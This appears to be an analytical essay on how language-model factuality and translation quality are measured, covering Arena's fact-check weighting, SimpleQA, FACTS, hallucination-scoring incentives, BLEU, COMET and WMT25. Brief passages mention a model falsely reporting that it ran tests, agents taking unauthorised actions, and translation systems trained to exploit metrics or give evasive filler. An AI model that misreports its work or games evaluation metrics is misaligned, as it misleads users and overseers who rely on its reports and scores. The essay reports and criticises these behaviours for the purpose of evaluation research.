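The judge that scored accuracy read only the prompt and the answer, so it may have missed errors that a web search would have exposed. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, the two judges agreed on whether accuracy was low, medium or high for an estimated 81% of answers, but they often disagreed on intermediate scores. The models in the study are also much weaker than today's.

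### Measuring errors instead of style

Arena presents fact checks as a more direct remedy than style control for misleading presentation. It argues that rewarding style is reasonable when clear prose and sensible formatting help people, but that attractive presentation can also make an error harder to notice. Arena therefore prefers to look for the error. It adds that people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know well, and that models are becoming better than people at checking facts.

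The argument is strong for claims that a web search can settle. For instance, a fact check can penalize an answer for giving a wrong dose, which style control can't do. The claim about using models as checkers also has some support. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, GPT-4o with a search tool did better than non-expert raters.

But the new ranking still counts votes won by false claims, alongside the fact-check results. In the Suez Canal example, a visitor's vote for answer A because of its extra detail still counts as a full win, while the fact check gives A 0.12. With the default weight, the combined score still favours A, at 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 0.78. Errors lower a model's ranking only over many such battles, and they lower it less when voters prefer the answers that contain them.

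### Choosing the weight

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the 25% weight is meant to be heavy enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top, but light enough to still reflect what people like. The choice of weight is a value judgement, so no experiment could show that 25% is correct. Someone checking a court deadline would want a higher weight than someone looking for ideas for a birthday party.

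In the two-model calculation with the default weight, a model with a perfect factuality outcome of 1 still needs at least a third of the votes to draw level with its rival, because 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.50. Winning a third of the votes corresponds to trailing by about 120 points, so a model with a larger lead would keep first place however inaccurate its answers were.

Whether inaccurate models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", as Arena states, therefore depends on how close the leaders are in votes. They were very close in early September, when IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, put Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points and all of the top ten above 1492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. By the same calculation, the lower model could overtake the higher one with an average factuality outcome of about 0.57.

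A small advantage in accuracy or a small change in the weight can thus decide which model comes first. Arena's launch post plotted models' scores against the weight, which lets readers see how much the scores depend on it. As of 15 July, though, visitors to the leaderboard could only switch the 25% weight on or off.

### What the average leaves out

Like FActScore, the average gives every claim equal weight, so answer A gets 0.76 whether the visitor asked when the Suez Canal opened or which seas it connects. It doesn't pick out the most important claims, as VITAL does, or weight errors by the harm they could do.

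The fact check also penalises minor errors more heavily than most readers would. Arena calls its checker "very pedantic" and says that people would prefer a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true to a slight one that is 100% true, unless the stakes are extremely high. Yet the factuality outcome always favours the slight answer, giving it about 0.73 at a temperature of 0.1. Arena uses this example to explain why it doesn't set the factuality weight to 100%, but the same preference still affects a quarter of the score at the default setting.

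The average leaves out many serious errors because they can't be checked on the web. A model might misread a contract that the user pasted in, or make a faulty argument from correct facts. Arena gives the example of a model that reports running all the tests on a program when it ran none. Such a model could have an excellent factuality rating and still mislead users about its work.

In 24% of the sampled text battles, neither answer made a checkable claim, often presumably because the visitor wanted a story, an opinion or help with wording. Those battles affect only the votes, but factuality has a weight of 25% in the combined ranking. A novelist who uses that ranking to choose a model is relying partly on how accurately each model answered other people's questions about law or chemistry.

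### Errors in the checker

A single mistake by the checking agents can change the result of a battle. If they wrongly reject one of an answer's five true claims, the answer's average falls by almost 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, this would turn a tie into a result of about 0.12. Over 130,000 battles, such mistakes will largely cancel out if they affect all models equally.

Even if the agents' probabilities are calibrated across all claims, they could be too low for a model that often mentions obscure details, because evidence for those details is harder to find. The comparison would then unfairly favor a model that sticks to well-known facts. Arena could test for this by comparing the agents' verdicts with human labels separately for each model.

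The agents are also AI systems, and they may favour some models over others. Arena (2026) reported that judge models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That finding is about judging which answer is better, which is more subjective than checking a date against a web page. But a search agent could still make the same factual errors as a ranked model from the same developer, and so accept false claims that another agent would catch.

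Using agents from several developers would reduce this risk. Arena took that step in November for its Alignment Index, a separate ranking of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or misreport their work. According to Releasebot, the index now uses judge models from several labs and flags a session only when most of them agree.

### Arena's customers

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service had annualized revenue of 100 million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Roof and Drew named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

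Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the site as free and independent. The July findings show no simple favouritism towards customers, since a higher factuality weight mostly helped OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok but hurt many of Google's. But Arena chooses the weight, the temperature and the rules for checkable claims, and each choice can help one customer and hurt another. The leading models are only a few points apart, so even a choice made in good faith could decide which company can advertise first place.

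## Grading short factual answers against a reference

Arena's agents have to search for evidence because nobody knows in advance what a visitor will ask. Evaluators who write their own questions can establish the answers beforehand, so a grader only has to compare two short texts. Short questions also make abstention easier to study, since a grader can usually tell a wrong date from an admission that the model doesn't know.

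### How SimpleQA works

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind, in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change. Annotators couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, but they could ask which city the couple met in. A question about a character's partner in a TV series had to specify the season.

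The annotator also supplied a web page that supported the answer and tried the question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of them got it wrong, the annotator had to write another question.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. To estimate how many errors remained, they gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third annotator. The automatic grader rejected 56 of this annotator's answers. Fifteen of these rejections were the grader's mistakes, and 13 were due to the annotator's. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The researchers therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about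 3%.

The grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the reference and the answer and assigns one of three grades. For the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even with hedging | Weghorst, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk too |
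| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two of them.

They summarise the grades with an F-score, which works like F1 but combines two other percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ not attempted, this works out as

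$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores, 38.4% and 35.0%, but GPT-4o answered nearly every question and got 61% of all questions wrong, while Claude declined to answer 35% and got 36% of all questions wrong.

The F-score also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always benefits from answering when it is more than 50% sure, but the actual threshold is half the current score, as with F1@K. A model with a score of 0.40 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

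### What the cleaning found

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. The team removed most of the others for reasons other than wrong reference answers, including 1,231 that shared a source page with another question and 809 whose source websites had restricted AI companies' use of their pages. About a third of all answers in the original were dates, and 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect these 119 came from annotators with an incentive to produce questions quickly.

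Haas and colleagues then checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicts between sources and removed 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated, but the two figures describe different sets of questions. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, Haas and colleagues had favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Questions with faulty reference answers are likely to pass that filter, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The same thing can happen in any benchmark whose developers select for difficulty.

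The grader also marked valid answers wrong. Its instructions required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure, so it rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 when the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference. Small counts still have to be exact, but medium-sized numbers can usually be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%. The ranges can be too generous. The castle question calls for the exact number of visitors, but the grader would now accept an answer that was off by 100,000.

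To find other grading problems, the team graded each answer ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. Some models had added information to a correct answer, and others had listed several candidates without choosing one. The team revised the instructions so that the grader would ignore extra information unless it contradicted the reference, and would treat a list with no chosen answer as not attempted.

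After the cleaning, Haas and colleagues removed questions that all three of their filter models could answer, to keep the test hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3%. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original test, but some of that drop was to be expected because the questions were selected partly based on which ones it got wrong. None of these models could search the web. Scores are nearly perfect with search, so the test is only useful for measuring a model's recall without it.

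### The FACTS Leaderboard

In December 2025, Google combined a test of memory with three other kinds of factual task in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | Questions | Task | A correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2,104 | Answer a short question from memory | Matches the reference |
| Search | 1,884 | Answer a harder question using a web search tool | Matches the reference |
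| Grounding | 1,719 | Write a long response based on a document | Fulfils the request, with every claim supported by the document |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | Answer a question about an image | Includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing known |

The memory questions cover things many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models all failed, then had three people check each one. In the search part, every model uses the same search engine. One search question is how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching that position.

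About half the questions in each part are private, so developers can't train models on them. Because Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs the evaluations, outsiders have to trust Google to keep the private questions from its own model developers.

A model's FACTS score is the average of its accuracy on the four parts. These were the top six of the 15 models at launch, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | FACTS score | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
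|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

Google's models took the top two places on Google's own test, but the choice of questions doesn't seem to explain their lead. For the search part, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and some that a Gemini model could answer by searching. If anything, that should have made the test harder for Gemini models.

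Scores were lowest on images, partly because one mistake is enough to fail a response. In one example, a model described a mural of the alphabet and covered all four essential facts. It failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the name was in black below it.

### Accurate answers that avoid the request

A model asked to summarise a document can avoid errors by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is true according to the document but useless, because it doesn't say what the challenges were.

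The grounding part therefore uses two checks. Judge models first decide whether the document supports every claim in the response, then whether the response adequately fulfils the request. A response that fails the second check counts as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true. The three-word biographies that one of the factuality training methods produced would also have counted as inaccurate under this rule.

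Jacovi and colleagues averaged scores from three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because judge models tend to give their own output higher scores. The current version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

Averaging doesn't help with errors that both judges make. Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges' verdicts on grounding with human verdicts on 320 responses. People had accepted about 79% of the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed more often. Cheng and colleagues chose these two because they were better at catching unsupported responses, but the published precision and recall imply that Gemini still accepted about half of the responses that people had rejected, and GPT-5 about a third.

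As judges, Gemini also rejected 17% of good responses and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If these rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be close to the highest possible score.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

The headline FACTS score counts only correct answers, so declining to answer lowers it as much as answering incorrectly. On the memory questions, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5, at 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and o3 only 2%, so o3 gave considerably more wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues report the share of attempted questions each model got right, which was 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for o3, but that figure doesn't affect the overall ranking.

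In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models keep inventing facts. Early in training, a model learns to imitate text, but no pattern in the text lets it work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. The researchers expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so a developer who wants a higher accuracy score has no reason to encourage that answer.

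Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented facts. They conclude that adding another test for invented facts would do little good while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

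OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example from SimpleQA. The last two rows add the score per 100 questions if each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one or three points.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
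| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than OpenAI's newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Counting errors puts the newer model ahead, which suits OpenAI, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should answer if its expected score is above zero:

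$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 - t$ gives $p(1 - t) - (1 - p)t > 0$. The two $pt$ terms cancel, which leaves $p > t$.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. At 70%, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy sets $t$ to zero, which makes any guess worth making.

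Negative marking is an old idea in school exams, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested it for SimpleQA. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can be cautious when the penalty is high and guess when it is low. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt it, including tests of coding. Some evaluations now penalise errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper in Nature, mentions a recent "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

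The Nature version also describes an experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this made every model less accurate as well as less often wrong, so a developer watching accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

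Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the scoring rule. They would have done better by never answering, so they must have overestimated how often they were right.

### Objections to the proposal

The experiment by Kalai and colleagues partly supports their argument about incentives. It shows that accuracy scoring can make a useful method look bad, but it doesn't measure how much leaderboards influence developers or how many invented facts would disappear if the scoring changed. Developers also have other reasons to reduce errors, such as keeping their customers.

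Stating a penalty also makes the test differ from ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would harm them. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Testing the same questions with and without the stated penalty would show whether the caution carries over to ordinary prompts.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but reply that any value gives a fair test when the question includes it, and that a single model can do well at every threshold. They also acknowledge that three grades are too few. Getting a birthday wrong by a day receives the same penalty as getting it wrong by a century, and a model can express doubt in other ways, such as giving only the year or asking which person the user means.

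Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of faulty references. Suppose 3% of the references are wrong and a model answers every question correctly. Its measured accuracy is 97%. With a penalty of 3, its average score is 0.97 − 0.03 × 3, or 0.88, and with a penalty of 9 it is 0.70. A benchmark with a high penalty would need much more accurate references for its scores to be reliable.

### Outdated references and biased judges

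Even a correct reference can go out of date. One published FACTS question asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record without specifying a date, and the reference answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Another fight would make that answer wrong. For the search part of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues asked three people whether each answer was likely to change within five years and dropped the question if any of them thought so. That lowers the risk, but someone still has to recheck the answers as the benchmark ages.

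Judge models have a different problem, a preference for their own answers, which Arena measured in September 2026. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that familiarity causes this preference. Judge models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to the models, whether or not the models had written it.

Some of this preference may be deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied tasks with checkable answers and found that a judge often preferred its own answer because that answer was better. Harmful self-preference arose mostly where the judge had got the answer wrong. Poor judging can also look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often judges vote for their own wrong answers with how often they vote for another model's. Across 37,448 queries,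 only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

A judge model has little opportunity to favour particular models when it grades answers against a short reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only grader for the FACTS memory questions, and it grades its own answers too, but Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking when they added o3 and Grok 4 as graders.

The risk is greater in the grounding part, where a judge has to assess a long response against a whole document. The top four models at launch were the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and two other Gemini models. This ranking could reflect favouritism, but GPT-5.1 scored only 50% and o3 only 36%, so GPT-5 didn't favour everything from its own developer. The first version also had a judge from Anthropic, but the current one doesn't. Publishing each judge's scores separately would let readers see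 whether either favours its own responses.

### What short questions predict about long answers

Developers chose questions for these tests that earlier models had failed, so a score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong in everyday use. A model that gets half of SimpleQA Verified wrong may still be right about most things people ask. In Arena's sample of ordinary conversations, for example, most claims passed the fact check.

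Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts in separate questions and in a longer request. The answers often didn't match. A model might correctly say when Einstein was born, then give another date when writing about his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the long answer a fact came up, and both correct and incorrect answers tended to come in runs.

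Scores on short questions predict even less about how well a model works with documents. Across the 15 models in the FACTS launch results, the rank correlation between the memory and grounding scores is about 0.28. Errors by the grounding judges may explain part of the mismatch, but some of the gaps are large. For example, o3 answered 57% of the memory questions correctly but scored 36% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on memory and 62% on grounding. Someone who wants a model to summarise contracts would learn more from the grounding score, even though the memory test is easier to grade.

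## Comparing translations with a reference

Comparing a model's answer with a reference works well when a question has one right answer, such as a person's birthday, but a paragraph can have dozens of good translations, and the reference is only one of them. Researchers have tested translation metrics against human judges since the 2000s, mainly through WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers set common tasks for competing systems. The results are an unusually long record of where these metrics go wrong and what happens when developers optimise for them.

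### How BLEU works

BLEU, the best-known translation metric, dates from 2002. It measures the fraction of a translation's word sequences that also appear in a human translator's reference. It does this separately for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, which gives four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$.

Plain precision is easy to exploit. The translation "the the the the" would score 4 out of 4 on single words against any reference containing "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each word at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, the score is 2 out of 4.

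Very short translations could also get high precision, and BLEU has no recall term to offset this. It uses a brevity penalty, BP, instead. For a translation of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, BP is 1 if $c$ is at least $r$, and $e^{1-r/c}$ if the translation is shorter. The full formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the reference is "The train to the coast leaves at noon every Sunday". One system writes "The train to the coast leaves at midnight every Sunday", and another writes "The coast train departs at noon every Sunday".

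| | "leaves at midnight" | "departs at noon" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9/10 | 7/8 |
| Two-word runs | 7/9 | 4/7 |
| Three-word runs | 5/8 | 2/6 |
| Four-word runs | 4/7 | 1/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The translation that would make a passenger miss the train scores more than twice as high as the one that gets everything right.

Evaluators usually add up the matches over a whole test set, so one unlucky paraphrase has little effect on the score. But a system that regularly words things differently from the translator still loses points. The score is usually multiplied by 100, and small leads on that scale are weaker evidence of better translation than they seem. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, calculated that a lead of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that a difference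 in BLEU is statistically significant, but that it takes a lead of 3 points to give 80% confidence that human judges would also see a significant difference.

### Metrics that learn from human scores

COMET, a newer metric, is designed to compare meanings instead of words. A neural network turns the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then uses them to predict a quality score. "Leaves" and "departs" should get similar numbers, so the good paraphrase about the train should lose few points.

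The network learns from human ratings how to score a translation. Lavie and colleagues tested the 2022 version, which was trained largely on ratings that human judges gave at WMT between 2017 and 2019. CometKiwi, a related metric, was trained on the same ratings but doesn't use a reference.

COMET is therefore only partly a ground-truth metric. It compares a translation with a reference, but it is trained on people's ratings, which determine how much each difference matters. If those raters overlooked mistakes in fluent text, COMET probably misses them too, and its agreement with human judges is not independent evidence that the judges are right. BLEU uses no ratings, but it depends heavily on one translator's choice of words.

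### How WMT's judges mark errors

For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected translations from 60 systems and had people evaluate the leading ones in 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media posts, fiction and speech transcripts, and the organisers chose difficult passages where they had enough material.

In 14 of the pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation. They highlighted each error in a passage, labelled it minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The guidelines described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

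For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They also recorded the type of each error, such as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake. A program, rather than the annotators, calculated the overall score, generally deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A passage with two minor errors and one major error would get −7.

Both methods produce more specific results than a preference score. Annotators using MQM don't give an overall impression, and those using Error Span Annotation give one only after looking for errors. In the first study by Hosking and colleagues, raters' scores matched the errors they found more closely when they looked for errors first. The WMT annotators could also see the source text, and many were professional translators or linguists.

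Their judgements were still far from uniform. When annotators scored the same translations, the correlation between them ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, and was only 0.23 for Chinese. Some worked very fast. English-to-Ukrainian annotators spent an average of 23 seconds per passage, though a typical passage had about 100 words. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict agreement, and each system received roughly 400 annotations, so random mistakes should largely average out, but the effects of habits that annotators share would not.

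A researcher who looked more closely at the Serbian results found some of these habits. Annotators had left nonexistent words unmarked and highlighted correct passages. Some had marked every word as an error because the system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

The researcher then re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, this time also marking passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. The GemTrans system, joint eighth in the official ranking, had the largest share of these, at 5.7% of its words, but it also made many grammatical errors. Ordinary error marking records the mistakes but gives no credit for good phrasing, which may be one reason fiction got the highest scores of any type of text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the human translation in both the official and the repeated evaluation.

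### Where human judges overruled the metrics

WMT's organisers first published an automatic ranking, which for most language pairs averaged five metrics: two from the COMET family, a similar trained metric called MetricX, and two judge models that scored translations without a reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in this ranking for every pair that humans also evaluated, except English to Bhojpuri.

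The human judges disagreed with the automatic ranking, placing Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group for only three of the 16 language pairs, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. In English to Japanese, the judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 79.9, behind six other systems. It was still very good for its size, and second only to Gemini in Russian and Czech. A year earlier, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had reported a similar gap for Unbabel-Tower70B, which led the automatic ranking but did not win with human judges in every language pair.

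The most extreme reversal in 2025 was in English to Egyptian Arabic. On the automatic scale, 1 is the best score.

| System | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian variety. CometKiwi could not detect this because it received neither a reference nor the name of the target language. Of the other four metrics, two compared the translation with a human reference, and the two judge models were given the target language in their prompt, but that wasn't enough to correct the ranking. An educated Egyptian could read a good text in Modern Standard Arabic, so a score near zero mostly means that the system didn't do what the task asked.

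Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify translations that an annotator had scored below 10. For Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator identified them with an F1 of 98%, compared with 84% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for COMET. A program that received only the source text, and so couldn't distinguish between translations of the same text, reached 76%.

Arena added fact checks because voters miss errors, whereas in translation, human judgments correct the automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers' early report, warned that the automatic results might be biased and that the human ranking would replace them. It identified systems that use metrics to choose their own translations as a likely source of the bias.

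### How optimising for a metric widens the gap

A system can generate many candidate translations of a passage and submit the one with the best score on a metric that needs no reference. In a variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system uses a metric to compare each candidate with all the others and keeps the one that is closest to the rest on average. Eleven of the 36 teams in 2025 reported using this variant.

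Selection exaggerates quality because no metric is perfect. Suppose a candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an error, $m = q + e$. The candidate with the highest $m$ is likely to have a high $q$, but also an $e$ in its favour. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected real share of any gain in $m$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error among the candidates. If the two vary equally, half the gain is real. Picking a candidate that scores 10 points above average would then improve the translation by about 5 points.

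The results for Command A, a large general model, are consistent with this. A second version was tuned for WMT and used minimum Bayes risk decoding, and human judges evaluated both versions in eight language pairs. The tuned version had a better automatic score in all eight, but its human score was higher in six, sometimes only slightly, and lower in two. The human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6 in English to Czech but fell from 74.0 to 34.6 in Egyptian Arabic.

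Training against a metric can widen the gap further. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward from two metrics. One was a larger version of a COMET metric used in the automatic ranking, and the other was a judge model that used the same method as the ranking's two judges. Training changes what the model writes, so it can produce more and more of whatever the metric overrates, whereas selection can exploit only the errors that favour an existing candidate. A reward for supported claims can produce filler in the same way. Kocmi and colleagues say only that this training may explain the system's lower human ranking, since they had no version without it to compare.

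Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how well metrics ranked many systems. They then repeated the analysis with only the systems that were very unlikely to have optimised for a metric, mainly general-purpose models and public translation services. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the metric and the human judges agreed on which was better, giving partial credit when a difference was uncertain. Guessing would score about 0.5. The table also shows agreement on translations of a single passage, which is on a different scale because it counts ties.

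| Metric | Given, besides the translation | All systems | Systems unlikely to be optimised | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Source | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

Removing the optimised systems noticeably improved COMET's agreement with human judgements but hardly changed BLEU's. Few developers still train systems to score well on BLEU, so its stability doesn't mean it is harder to exploit.

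Sentinel-cand is a deliberately limited metric, trained to predict quality from the translation alone. It can't measure whether a translation is accurate, only whether it reads like a good one. It still ranked systems better than CometKiwi, which also uses the source text. When the optimised systems were removed, Sentinel-cand's agreement with human judgements rose even more than COMET's, so those systems may have been producing text that looked better than it was.

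Trained metrics, which had beaten BLEU in recent years, did unusually poorly in 2025. The passages were longer and harder than before, and the languages were more varied. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the change.

Optimising for a metric can also produce real improvements. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model to score higher on a metric that needs no reference translation. Its developers confirmed the gains with human evaluators. That check matters because a higher score on the metric used in training can't show how much the translations have improved.

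### When the reference is worse than the translation

Using a reference-based metric means assuming that the reference is at least as good as the translation being scored. In 2025, professional agencies supplied references for 15 of the language pairs that people evaluated, and annotators scored these references alongside the systems' translations without treating them as correct. The references were in the top group for only six pairs.

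The human translation beat the best system by 10 points in English to Icelandic. In English to Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translation, which got 82.1 while the best system got 88.4. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the agencies' translations did not go through the checks that a published or sworn translation would, and that the annotators may have had their own preferences in style and vocabulary. When a system writes something better than the reference, its BLEU score is likely to be lower because it differs from the reference.

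Lavie and colleagues compared three language pairs in which the reference translation ranked low with five in which it alone ranked first. BLEU's agreement with human rankings was 0.15 lower in the pairs with poor references. Several judge models that used no reference did better in those pairs, by up to 0.20.

A poor reference can hurt BLEU, but it can't explain why judges that never receive the reference did better on the pairs with poor references. The most likely cause is the difference in languages. The pairs with poor references were translations into Russian, Chinese and German, while those with strong references included Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic. Language models have far more training text in the larger languages, so they probably both translate and judge them better. Differences between the languages may also have caused some of BLEU's drop, even though the judges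 did better.

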